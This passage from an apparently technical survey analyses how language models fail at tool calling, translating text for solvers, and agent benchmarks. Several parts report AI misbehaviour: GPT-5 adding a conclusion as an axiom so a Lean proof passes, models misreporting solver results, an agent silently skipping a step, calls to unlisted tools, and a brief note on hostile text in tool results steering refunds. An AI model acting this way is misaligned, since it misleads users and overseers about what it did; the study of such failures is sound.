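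With all the changes combined, the model failed 22 dialogues that it had previously got right, and 20 of these failures were visible because the call was invalid or incomplete. Software that sent the validation errors back to the model repaired 19 of the 22. On a second benchmark with more severe changes, all 45 new failures were visible and the software repaired 33. Running the same prompt again without the error messages helped little. GPT-4o mini lost only 2.5 points on the second benchmark, so stronger models may be less sensitive to these changes.

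To check that their changes were realistic, Chattopadhyay and colleagues read 11 entries in the official change logs of Notion and Stripe. Six matched the researchers' changes to descriptions and parameters, and three resembled their addition of similar tools. Such changes do happen, but 11 entries from two companies cannot show how often an agent encounters them or how often they cause a wrong call.

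### Requests that lack a required value

Xiong and colleagues found that removing a value from the request does more damage than most changes to the tools. When a value is missing, the model should usually ask for it. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether models do so, and the source of the finding about made-up values in the review by Albayaydh and colleagues. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 real programming interfaces. Of the faulty requests, 56.0% lacked a necessary detail, 17.3% contained a wrong detail, 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do, and 11.3% were ambiguous.

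The team built a test from 200 requests with these faults. They compared ordinary prompting with prompting that added an instruction to check, before each call, whether the request contains everything the tool needs, and to ask the user for anything missing. The table covers the requests that lacked a detail.

| Model | Asked the right question | With the instruction | Made the right calls | With the instruction |
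|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

The team attributes guessing to training on next-token prediction, but the experiment does not test this. By default, o3-mini never asked for the missing detail, though it could often spot what was missing once the prompt told it to look. Asking did not guarantee the right calls, and even with the instruction no model in the table made them more than 58% of the time.

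A model that asked about everything would do well on a test in which every request is faulty. The team therefore also tried 200 clear requests, and the instruction did not lower performance on them. On the incomplete requests, however, the instruction led o3-mini to ask an average of 0.42 unnecessary questions each. *AgentAbstain* (2026) includes a similar check by pairing requests that lack a value with versions on which the agent should act. It also cites a benchmark in which ten models asked for clarification too rarely, and did so less adequately as conversations grew longer.

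Asking for a missing value and noticing a missing tool are different skills. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) includes case studies of both. When a user told Qwen3-8B to fill up the car but didn't give an amount, the model asked how many liters. When the fueling tool was missing and the user wanted the tank filled and the engine started, the model started the engine and skipped the fueling without telling the user.

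Another model, xLAM-2-8b, called the absent tool anyway in 92.3% of the 78 failures that the researchers checked. In one case it placed a stock order through a tool that was not on its list, then placed a duplicate order when the tool became available. Software that rejects calls to unlisted tools would have stopped the first order, but it would not have made the model tell the user that the purchase was impossible.

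### Hostile text in tool results

Tool results can contain text that an outsider wrote to influence the model, for example in a web page or an email. Typed tools limit the damage because the model can only take actions it has tools for. But the text may still affect which tool the model calls and with which arguments. An $80 refund for a "damaged" grinder satisfies the schema even if an outsider suggested it. Some designs fix the sequence of calls before the model reads any untrusted text, so the text cannot add or replace a call, though it can still supply a wrong value for a planned one. This makes the agent less flexible. If the shop's agent has planned only to look up an order and refund the shipping fee, it cannot hand the case to staff when the lookup returns something unexpected, unless the plan allowed for that.

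## Error analyses of pipelines that translate text for a solver

A clinical calculator has its formula built in, whereas a solver works out what follows from any set of rules and facts written in a formal language. The model therefore often has to write the rules as well as the values. Researchers call a system that pairs a language model with a solver neurosymbolic. A wrong answer nearly always comes from an error in the formalization, so researchers can look for the fault by comparing the program with the text.

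### From text to program to answer

Most of these pipelines follow the same steps:

1. The model reads the text and picks names for the things and properties in it, such as `damaged`. Logicians call these names predicates.
2. It writes the rules and facts with those names.
3. The solver runs the program. A logic programming system such as Prolog tries to derive the answer from the rules and facts. A constraint solver such as Z3 looks for values that meet all the conditions at once. A proof checker such as Lean checks a proof that the model has written.
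4. Software returns the result as the answer, or an error message if the program did not run.

Suppose the shop's policy is to refund damaged goods unless the customer has accepted a replacement. Order 5120, a teapot, arrived broken, and the customer has accepted a replacement, so the shop owes no refund. In Prolog, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and `\+` means "it cannot be proved that".

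```
damaged(5120).
replaced(5120).

refund(X) :- damaged(X), \+ replaced(X).   % correct rule
refund(X) :- damaged(X), replaced(X).      % "unless" read as "if"
```

Prolog cannot derive `refund(5120)` if the program contains only the correct rule, but it does if the program contains only the incorrect one. That derivation is valid, because the order is both damaged and replaced and the incorrect rule grants a refund to every such order. The run produces no error message.

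| Damaged? | Replacement accepted? | Policy | Mistranslated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | refund | no refund |
| yes | yes | no refund | refund |
| no | no | no refund | no refund |
| no | yes | no refund | no refund |

The two rules agree on undamaged goods, so a tester who tried only those would not notice the mistake.

A missing fact can cause the same harm. *A Comparative Study of Neurosymbolic AI Approaches to Interpretable Logical Reasoning* (Chen, 2025) points out that Prolog's negation means that a statement cannot be proved, not that it is false. If the model omits `replaced(5120)`, the program issues the refund even when the rule is correct.

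### Running and being right

Researchers usually report the share of problems for which these pipelines produce a usable program, and the accuracy on those problems. Ni and colleagues let GPT-4 make 20 attempts at each law school admission question, and the two rates for this setup multiply to 78.4%. They report much lower results on the same questions with fewer attempts and with an earlier pipeline.

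| System | Usable program | Right among usable | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, an earlier pipeline | 32.6% | 60.0% | 19.6% |
| Draft-and-Prune, 1 attempt | 43.3% | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| Draft-and-Prune, 20 attempts | 91.7% | 85.5% | 78.4% |

Going from 1 attempt to 20 more than doubled the share of usable programs and hardly changed the accuracy among them. In Draft-and-Prune, a usable program must run and allow exactly one answer option, because each question has exactly one right option. With GPT-4o and one attempt, 45% of questions yielded a usable program. In a separate test that evidently left out the one-option requirement, 97% of programs ran, and only 47% of those gave the right answer. About half of the programs that ran had therefore allowed no option or several.

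*Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists errors that stop a program from running, including unmatched parentheses, variables without an "every" or "some", unknown operators, and predicates that change their number of arguments, such as `Sees(Tiger, Mouse)` in one line and `Sees(Mouse)` in another. A parser or prover catches all of these. A formula with the wrong operator or predicate still parses, so the team had only the accuracy of the final answers as a rough measure of semantic errors.

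The study also trained four small models on examples of correct translations. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people, training raised the share of Gemma-3-4B's programs that ran from 58.1% to 66.0%, and the share of right answers from 33.0% to 37.0%. The gain in right answers was about half the gain in programs that ran.

The results of Chen's experiment depend heavily on how failed runs are scored. The pipeline answers yes/no questions, such as whether Leonardo da Vinci trained Jackson Pollock. A model writes relevant premises from its own knowledge, a model translates them into the logic language Clingo, and the solver derives the answer. Chen ran the pipeline with and without software that enforces Clingo's grammar. The paper does not specify whether its accuracy figures count failed runs as wrong, so the last two rows of the table show the results under both assumptions.

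| | No enforcement | Grammar enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Reported accuracy | 48.5% | 54.5% |
| Right among answered questions, if accuracy counts failed runs as wrong | 59.0% | 55.3% |
| Right among all questions, if accuracy leaves failed runs out | 39.9% | 53.7% |

If failed runs count as wrong, enforcement added answers to 16.3% of the questions but correct answers to only 6.0%. About 37% of the added answers would then be right, which is worse than a coin toss. If accuracy excludes failed runs, enforcement helped much more.

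Neither reading isolates the effect of enforcement, because the enforced version used CodeQwen1.5-7B for the translation and the unenforced version used Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model far weaker than current ones. Llama 2 scored 60.6% when it reasoned in ordinary language. Chen attributes the remaining gap to semantic errors in translation. For example, the solver could not compare the year "1519" in one premise with "16th century" in another.

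### Wrong constraints that trigger no message

Stronger models make few syntax errors, but other translation errors remain. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 100 problems in each of four areas: calendar scheduling, trip planning, meeting planning and logic puzzles. The models either solved a problem directly or wrote a program to solve it, in plain Python or for Z3. If the program crashed or found no plan, software reported this to the model, which could try again up to five times.

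In the two models examined in detail, syntax errors were rare. The feedback removed most of them and fixed most of the programs that had found no plan. Wrong plans remained, because the software reports no error when a program returns a plan. Amonkar and colleagues could recognize the wrong plans only because they had written out every constraint of the scheduling problems by hand.

They then read 80 faulty programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5. Most of the faults, including 95% of Qwen3's, were incorrectly written constraints. In one case, the model used a start time as an end time. Missing constraints and misuse of the solver were much less common.

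Writing programs scored below direct solving in most of the 24 combinations of model and problem area. It also handled large problems no better than direct solving did, even though a translation only has to grow with the text, while the number of possible plans grows much faster. When the models wrote Python with feedback, their accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half their accuracy on the fifth with the fewest in 10 of 12 combinations. Errors may add up here as they do in long chains of tool calls, since each constraint is another chance to make a mistake.

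Some programs did not formalize the problem. The model worked out a plan in its reasoning, then wrote a program that only printed it. A log would record the answer as the code's output, although the code had not solved or checked anything.

### Tax returns in Prolog

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) measured what such errors cost, using 100 invented cases from the SARA benchmark. Each case asks how much tax somebody owes under nine simplified sections of US tax law. The benchmark's creators had translated the law and the cases into Prolog by hand, providing a reliable answer key. An answer counted as right only if it matched the key to the dollar.

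The models worked in three ways. In the direct method, the model read the law and the case and calculated the tax itself. In the second, it translated the relevant rules and the facts into Prolog. In the third, it received the handwritten rules and translated only the facts, after seeing the five most similar cases with their translations. In both Prolog methods, the system abstained if the program crashed, gave no proper answer or ran for more than 10 seconds. A stricter version ran the pipeline twice and abstained unless the two answers agreed.

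The researchers then estimated the price a company would have to charge to break even if it paid for its system's mistakes. This price is the average cost over all cases. Each abstention costs $270, the average amount Americans spend on filing their taxes. Overstating the tax costs the whole excess. Understating it by more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the amount owed costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, and other shortfalls cost nothing. For somebody who owes $20,000, an answer of $26,000 costs $6,000, an answer of $14,000 costs $1,200, and an answer of $16,000 costs nothing.

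| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| | Writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $228.89 |
| | Writes facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| | Facts only, two runs must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| | Writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |
| | Writes facts only | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60.26 |
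| | Facts only, two runs must agree | 74 | 8 | 18 | $58.13 |
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| | Writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| | Writes facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| | Facts only, two runs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |

When GPT-5 wrote the rules as well as the facts, it got 23 fewer cases right than when it calculated directly. The price still fell by more than half, because the system abstained in 34 cases and gave 11 fewer wrong answers. A company that valued right answers more highly, or whose customers resented being turned away without an answer, might prefer the direct method.

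The handwritten rules made the largest difference for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Since those rules are correct by the benchmark's standard, the remaining wrong answers must come from the facts the models wrote.

The price depends much more on the size of the errors than on their number. With facts only, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each abstained five times, which adds $13.50 to each model's price per case. The rest comes from wrong answers. GPT-4.1's eight wrong answers cost $23,449 in total, and GPT-5's nine cost $228.

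This also explains why requiring agreement helped GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5. The requirement cut the total cost of GPT-4.1's wrong answers to $228, so the price fell from $247.99 to $40.08. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from nine to six, but their total cost stayed at $228, and five more abstentions nearly doubled the price. The $15.78 is attributed to the agreement check in the paper's discussion, but the results table lists that price for a single run and $29.28 for the check.

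These prices are rough. The margin of error for GPT-4.1 with facts only is ±$342, more than the price itself. The estimate also leaves out the cost of translating the law by hand, which would be considerable for the real tax code.

### Rules that lack the words for a case

In *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write a vocabulary, a set of rules and a program for calculating the tax, based on the same simplified law. Other models then described each case in this vocabulary. They failed in three ways.

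Some cases needed words that the vocabulary lacked. In one, Alice earned $33,408 and had four itemized deductions totaling $9,582. The vocabulary had no term for itemized deductions, so the model recorded only her income and that she was unmarried, and the calculated tax was too high. The shop's refund tool similarly has no term for a parcel that never arrives.

In other cases the vocabulary was adequate, but the models did not combine its terms correctly. For joint returns, they recorded that a couple was married and filed together but left out the separate statement linking the two spouses. The program needed this link to add up their incomes, but nothing in the vocabulary indicated that it was required.

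The remaining failures came from the program itself, which sometimes applied the wrong status when a taxpayer qualified for more than one, such as surviving spouse and head of household.

### Facts that contradict each other

The benchmark's cases are consistent, but real clients may give conflicting information. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into cases from the same benchmark, for example by adding a statement that a couple files jointly to a case in which they file separately. The models could return a dollar amount, or null if the facts did not settle the answer. The models calculated the tax without a solver, but a model that writes facts for a solver has to read the same text.

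The table shows the four models that did well on the original cases. In a separate call, the researchers asked each model only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent.

| Model | Abstained when solving | Gave the answer to the original case | Flagged the contradiction when checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
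| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |

The models could recognize most of the contradictions but rarely acted on them while solving. Making the system abstain whenever the check reported a contradiction raised abstention on these cases to between 70% and 83% for all six models, and lowered accuracy on the original cases by at most 5.1 percentage points. Solving each case three times and abstaining when the answers differed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, but this was a weak test of repetition because four of the models ran with settings that make their answers nearly identical every time.

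The check works only for contradictions. On the original, solvable cases, it reported a missing fact 80% of the time, often with some justification, since the cases leave out details that a strict reader could ask for. It also caught fewer of the conflicts about dependents, between 30% and 59% across the four models. A child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions, so "has a child" and "no dependents" can both be true.

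Whether a solver detects a contradiction depends on the solver's language and the translation. Prolog accepts both `files_jointly(alice)` and `files_separately(alice)`, and the result depends on how the rules use them. Z3 reports a conflict only if the program also contains the rule that nobody can do both. If the model translates only one of the two statements, no solver can detect the conflict.

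### Axioms that the text does not contain

A model can also add statements. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real confidentiality agreements. The task is to decide whether a clause entails a given statement, contradicts it or does neither. The model translates both into logic, and Z3 tests whether they can be true together. If the clause and the negation of the statement cannot both be true, the clause entails the statement.

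Lawyers read contracts with assumptions that the text leaves out. For example, a clause may let the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. To conclude that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, a reader must assume that the agreement states that purpose. The researchers relabeled 400 examples without allowing such assumptions, and 71 changed from entailment to neutral. Two trained annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

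The pipeline's prompt asked the models to write out such assumptions, and some of what they wrote had no basis in the text. For example, one clause only obliged each party to return materials on request, but the translation added permissions and obligations that survive the agreement. Wang and colleagues describe invented axioms as a recurring pattern but do not count them, so their study cannot show how often these axioms lead to a wrong answer.

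When told to run the solver on the formulas and report its result, the models often reported a conclusion that the solver did not reach when the researchers ran it. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, or 28.6% for Qwen when invalid inputs are excluded. A tool-only system prevents this, because only the solver's actual result counts. But the solver cannot use an assumption that the model left out of the formulas, and the models' own conclusions matched the labels more often than the solver's did. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 83.0% with its own conclusions and 74.5% with Z3.

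### Bending a translation to make a proof pass

If a model writes both the axioms and the proof, it could choose axioms that make the proof easy. Lean would accept the result, since it checks only whether the proof follows from the axioms. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. The models had to determine whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises.

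In one set of tests, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in a single pass. The researchers sometimes told it which answer to prove, with one prompt for "true" and another for "false". Some of these prompts also included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough.

The models mostly reported failure rather than force a proof. When they were free to choose the answer and chose true or false, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. Another language model judged 124 of the wrong answers and found that 95 rested on a faithful translation. Unfaithful translations made up 34.7% of the errors with the hint and 16.0% without it, but these shares represent only 17 and 12 cases. In seven problems the premises contradicted each other, which allows a valid proof of both a conclusion and its opposite.

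In the other set of tests, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem. The instruction for a second call was to add the proof and leave the rest unchanged. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (about 12%). The judge classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it made errors in the first step instead.

One problem shows both patterns. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a link between Tokyo and the last summer Olympics, which the premises do not state explicitly.

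- GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom. Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still gave its answer as uncertain.
- DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as winning the most medals at the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. The proof was trivial, and DeepSeek-R1 answered "true", which matches the answer key.

Code can detect GPT-5's change by comparing the axioms before and after the second call, and a developer could make the software reject any proof that changes them. The same comparison doesn't detect the mistranslation behind DeepSeek-R1's proof, and the judge missed it too. Accuracy scores even favor DeepSeek-R1 here, because its answer is counted as correct. Some published proofs are likewise valid but prove misstated theorems.

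### What the checks can catch

Every automatic remedy checks the translation against something other than the text's intended meaning. Solver feedback checks it against the rules of the formal language. When Ni and colleagues tested repair without the filter, two rounds raised the share of GPT-4o's programs that ran from 87.8% to 97.4%, and accuracy among the programs that ran from 41.1% to 46.9%. A third round raised the share that ran to 97.8%, but accuracy among those programs fell to 37.3%. A model given only an error message may fix the line by dropping part of its meaning, though the test does not establish that this caused the fall in accuracy.

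Several attempts help mainly when there is a way to choose between them. With GPT-4 and 20 attempts, a majority vote was right on 45.1% of the law school questions. Adding the filter for a single right option raised this to 78.4%. The mistranslated refund rule would pass any such filter because it gives a single clear answer for every order.

The method also uses many more tokens. For GPT-4o, 20 attempts took about 125,000 tokens per question, compared with about 6,300 for one. The method helps strong models less. DeepSeek-R1 improved from 83.0% when it reasoned in ordinary language to 93.8% with 10 attempts, but Kimi K2.5 scored about 95.5% either way.

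Of GPT-4's 51 remaining failures, 19 were abstentions because no program passed the filter. In another 16, only wrong programs passed. In the last 16, a right program passed but lost the vote. More attempts might help with the first group, but a vote cannot correct a mistake that most attempts share, and an ambiguous sentence is likely to mislead the same model in the same way each time. This also limits the agreement check in the tax experiment, where in five cases GPT-4.1 reached the same wrong answer both times.

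Abstention depends on the same signals. A system that abstains when a program crashes, two runs disagree or a check reports a contradiction still answers if none of these happens, as with order 5120.

A complete test would compare the translation with a correct one, case by case. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* for constraints such as "if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward". This rule forbids one of the eight possible combinations of its three yes/no facts, a stationary car at a green light with a clear road. If a model leaves out the condition about the road, its rule also forbids a stationary car at a green light when the road is not clear. Some earlier benchmarks would accept the faulty rule because they check only whether a formula can be satisfied, and this one can. Bortolotti and colleagues instead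 count the combinations that each formula allows. They call a formula strict if it forbids a valid combination and permissive if it allows an invalid one.

Such an error analysis needs a correct formula to compare with, and a system in use doesn't have one for each new text. People can write one in advance for text that stays the same, such as a tax law or a refund policy. In the tax experiment, handwritten rules and translated examples together raised GPT-5's correct answers from 53 to 86. The model still has to translate each customer's facts, and somebody would have to compare that translation with the customer's message to find the remaining errors.

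## How agent benchmarks sort their failures

Unlike new requests to a system in use, benchmark tasks have known right outcomes, which the designers work out in advance. They let an agent call tools until it stops, then compare the result with the right outcome. Some benchmarks compare the tool calls, some the records the calls leave behind, and some the agent's final text. A mistake that does not affect what a benchmark compares cannot lower the score, so two benchmarks can rank the same agent's mistakes in different orders.

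### Three places to check the result

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) checks the model's calls. Karumuri and colleagues describe its 2025 test of single calls as a yes/no match, in which software splits each call into parts, such as the function's name and arguments, and compares them with the expected call.

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which simulate customer service, mainly check the final state of the database. Any sequence of calls passes if it leaves the same records as the correct one.

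*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) grades only the agent's final reply. It splits each correct answer into separate facts, and a language model checks whether the reply contains each one.

Suppose that in a benchmark's correct run, the agent looks up order 4471, refunds $12 and tells the customer about the refund. The three checks would treat the following mistakes differently.

| What the agent does | Calls | Database | Final text |
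|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the amount and refunds $12 without looking up the order | fail | pass | pass |
| Refunds $80 but tells the customer it was $12 | fail | fail | pass |
| Refunds $12 but tells the customer it was $80 | pass | pass | fail |

In a tool-only system, the last row is not an error, but a benchmark that grades the text would count it as one and miss the $80 refund. Matching the tool calls catches both errors that matter here, but it can also fail an agent for a harmless detour, such as looking up the order twice.

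On BFCL, leading models in 2025 were fairly good at choosing a function for a single request, according to Albayaydh and colleagues. They did much worse over several turns, over long sequences of calls, and when they had to decide whether to call a function at all. Where a request needed several functions, models in their dedicated function-calling modes, which are meant to produce cleaner calls, made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 times for models that received the functions in an ordinary prompt.

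### Twenty models on MCP-Atlas

MCP-Atlas has 1,000 tasks that run on 36 real servers with 220 tools. In each task, the agent sees 6 to 37 tools, about 15 on average, and needs about four of them. The request never names a tool. In one example, a user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, plus the start date and region of whichever of their own campaigns had the highest engagement rate. The agent has to search an archive of papers, find the right database in the user's workspace and query it.

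The correct answer to a task averages about five facts. The judging model gives 1 point for each fact the reply covers, half a point for each it partly covers, and 0 otherwise. The task passes if the average score is at least 0.75, so a reply can leave out one of five facts and still pass.

In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored highest of the 20 models at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last at 40.2%. With a pass mark of 0.90, Muse Spark's score drops to 71.2% and GPT-5.5's from 75.3% to 56.4%. Replacing the judging model changed scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the best scores are probably higher now.

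The 20 models failed about 6,900 times in total. For each failure, a language model compared the run with a correct sequence of calls and picked the main fault from a list of 11. Bandi and colleagues count four of these faults as tool-call failures, and together they make up 36.7% of the total:

- **No tool use (10.5%):** the agent answers from memory.
- **Poor recovery (10.3%):** the agent repeats a failed call unchanged, or gives up.
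- **Wrong tool (9.0%):** the agent picks a tool that cannot supply the fact.
- **Malformed parameters (6.9%):** the agent picks the right tool but fills it in wrongly.

The last label does not measure structural errors alone, since it covers wrong values as well as missing arguments and wrong types.

The other seven faults, classed as cognitive in the study, account for 63.3%. The most common are stopping before the task is complete (18.7%), misunderstanding the task (15.1%), and faulty synthesis, or combining correct results in the wrong way (12.0%). So most failures happened outside the tool calls themselves.

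The overall shares also depend on which models took part. OpenAI's o3 Pro made no call in 40.1% of its failures, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 25.7%, GPT-5.1 in 22.9% and Muse Spark in 1.8%. The first three account for more than half of all the failures without a call.

### From stopping early to combining results wrongly

Bandi and colleagues report that the newest models rarely stop too early but more often combine the evidence wrongly. They give each fault as a share of a model's failures, so multiplying that share by the number of failed tasks gives an approximate count out of 1,000 tasks.

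| Model | Failed tasks | Stopped early | Faulty synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 232 | 84 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 209 | 8 | 52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 294 | 122 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 247 | 9 | 49 |

Faulty synthesis also became more common in absolute terms. Between the two Claude models, early stopping fell by 76 tasks but total failures fell by only 23, so other faults must have replaced most of the early stops. Early stopping had probably hidden some of these faults, since an agent that stops before it has gathered the evidence can't combine it wrongly, and its failure label doesn't show whether it would have.

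The labeling itself may also have changed. One other model, GLM-5.1, shows the same pattern, and these three newer models differ from the other 17 in several ways at once:

| Share of a model's failures | Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 | The other 17 models |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 3.6% to 3.8% | 11.0% to 42.8% |
| Wrong tool | 1.7% to 4.0% | 6.6% to 14.1% |
| Logical error | 8.8% to 11.2% | 1.2% to 5.2% |

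It would be surprising if models from three companies had changed so similarly while Muse Spark, the best model in the study, still resembled the older ones. A different version of the judge model that assigns the labels, or a change in its instructions, could produce the same pattern. Bandi and colleagues warn that a new judge version can shift the numbers. Relabeling the old and new runs with one judge would show whether the models themselves had changed.

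### If the answer had to go through a typed call

In MCP-Atlas, the agent submits its answer as free text, so the benchmark is not tool-only. A tool-only version would require the agent to call a tool named `submit_answer`, with one parameter for each requested fact, and would count nothing else. Bandi and colleagues did not run this version, so the last column of the table is an inference from the definitions of the labels.

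| Label in MCP-Atlas | Share of failures | Where the error would lie |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 18.7% | Tool choice |
| No tool use | 10.5% | Tool choice |
| Poor recovery | 10.3% | Tool choice |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% | Tool choice |
| Faulty synthesis | 12.0% | Argument selection |
| Misread result | 7.6% | Argument selection |
| Malformed parameters | 6.9% | Argument selection |
| Invented fact | 4.1% | Argument selection |
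| Misunderstood task | 15.1% | Input framing |
| Logical error | 4.1% | Input framing |
| Ignored a condition | 1.7% | Input framing |

An agent that stops early would make an error of tool choice, calling `submit_answer` when it should have made another lookup. An agent that misreads a result would submit a wrong value. One that misunderstands the task would submit a correct answer to a different question, such as the total revenue for a year when the user asked for the December average.

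In this sorting, tool choice accounts for 48.5% of failures, argument selection for 30.6% and input framing for 20.9%. The order depends on how two of the faults are classified. Poor recovery often means resending the same wrong values, and a logical error can be a badly chosen filter. If both counted as errors of argument selection, that group would come first with 45.0%, and tool choice would fall to 38.2%. Under either sorting, the typed call does not rule out any of the 11 faults. The 63.3% of failures that happened outside the tool calls would instead happen inside the last call.

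The typed call could still change how often each fault occurs. Parameter names would remind the agent of the user's request, which might prevent some early stops. But a required parameter could also lead it to submit a value it never looked up. In the advertising example, three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, so the agent could not give the full answer if the schema accepted only one start date. A calculator could do some of the synthesis, but the agent would still choose which column to average.

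One benchmark, *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), requires agents to give their final numbers in a fixed JSON format. It has 403 tasks in weather, climate and geography, and provides 77 tools. In June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a wrong or missing answer format in 85.1% of its failed tasks, and the open model Qwen3.5-35B in 77.2%. Schema enforcement could prevent most of these errors. But even Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model, got only 22.9% of values within the allowed margin.

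### Agents that write before they look things up

A database check cannot show whether an agent followed the required procedure. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the sequence of calls against rules about which calls the agent must make, which it must not make, and which must come before others. In one task, a user asks for a monitor that the warehouse has in stock. The agent must check the inventory, and it fails if it orders a new monitor.

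GPT-5.4 wrote the rules for each task from a manual, and separately wrote a formal description of what the manual allows. The solver Z3 then searched for sequences of calls that satisfied the rules but broke the formal description, or the reverse, and GPT-5.4 repaired the faulty side. The researchers read the 297 tasks that passed this process and still removed 12 more, some because a rule accepted only one exact wording of an argument.

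Of the 285 remaining tasks, 132 use policies and tools from τ²-bench. Six models tried each task five times. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and several open models, but none of the largest commercial ones. The results from May 2026 include 10,895 rule violations.

| Broken rule | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that an ordering rule refers to | 18% |
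| The agent made a forbidden call | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 2% |
| The agent met none of several permitted alternatives | 1% |

Missing calls account for 76% of the broken rules. The missing call was most often a lookup, such as checking the stock or reading the details of an order. Many of the forbidden calls were writes, meaning calls that change something, that the agent made without first doing the required lookup. In the τ²-bench tasks, the most common forbidden call was handing the customer to a human, usually because the agent gave up on a request that the policy expected it to handle.

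The 76% probably overstates how often agents skipped a call. A required call counts as missing unless the agent used the right tool with matching arguments, so a lookup with the wrong order number gets the same label as no lookup. One mistake can also break several rules. An agent that changes an order without reading the item details can fail one rule for the missing lookup and another for the forbidden change.

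Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent wrote before it had read anything. On the airline tasks, the open model GPT-OSS did so in 31.4% of attempts and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4.5%, while Qwen3.6-36B, the strongest model overall, never did. They suggest that Qwen3.6-36B did best on the airline and retail tasks because it read first. That may be part of the reason, but two weaker models also never wrote first on the retail tasks.

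The measure of premature writes misses cases where a model reads something before writing, but not enough. In the most detailed example, a customer wants to swap one item in an order for another. Qwen3.6-36B made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly stopped. Two smaller models looked up the order and then immediately tried to change it, in all five attempts. Because they had read something first, this does not count as a premature write.

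If the tool rejects changes to such an order, the database stays the same and all three models pass a final-state check. Whether the smaller models did harm therefore depends on the tool's code. The shop could similarly make `issue_refund` reject any call for an order that the agent has not looked up.

### Wrong values or missing calls

Published breakdowns disagree about whether agents more often leave out calls or fill them in wrongly. The table compares four of them.

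| Benchmark | Whose calls | Most common fault | How the study counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Tool Calling | 24 models from 2024 and early 2025 | Omitted tool: 50% to 94% of each model's errors in choosing tools | Separate totals for tool errors and argument errors |
| MANTRA | 6 models, May 2026 | Missing required call: 58% of broken rules | Several broken rules per run |
| TerraBench | Large and small models, June 2026 | Wrong argument values: 69.5% to 96.8% of each model's failed tasks | Several labels per task |
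| Agent Seer | One model writing test scenarios, 2026 | Wrong argument values: 223 of 391 records | Lowest score for each record |

The percentages have different denominators, so they cannot be compared across rows, and sometimes not even within one study. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, compared calls with reference calls for 1,750 requests. For every model, the most common error in choosing tools was omitting one. But errors in choosing tools and errors in arguments are separate categories that each add up to 100%, so the percentages do not show which kind was more frequent.

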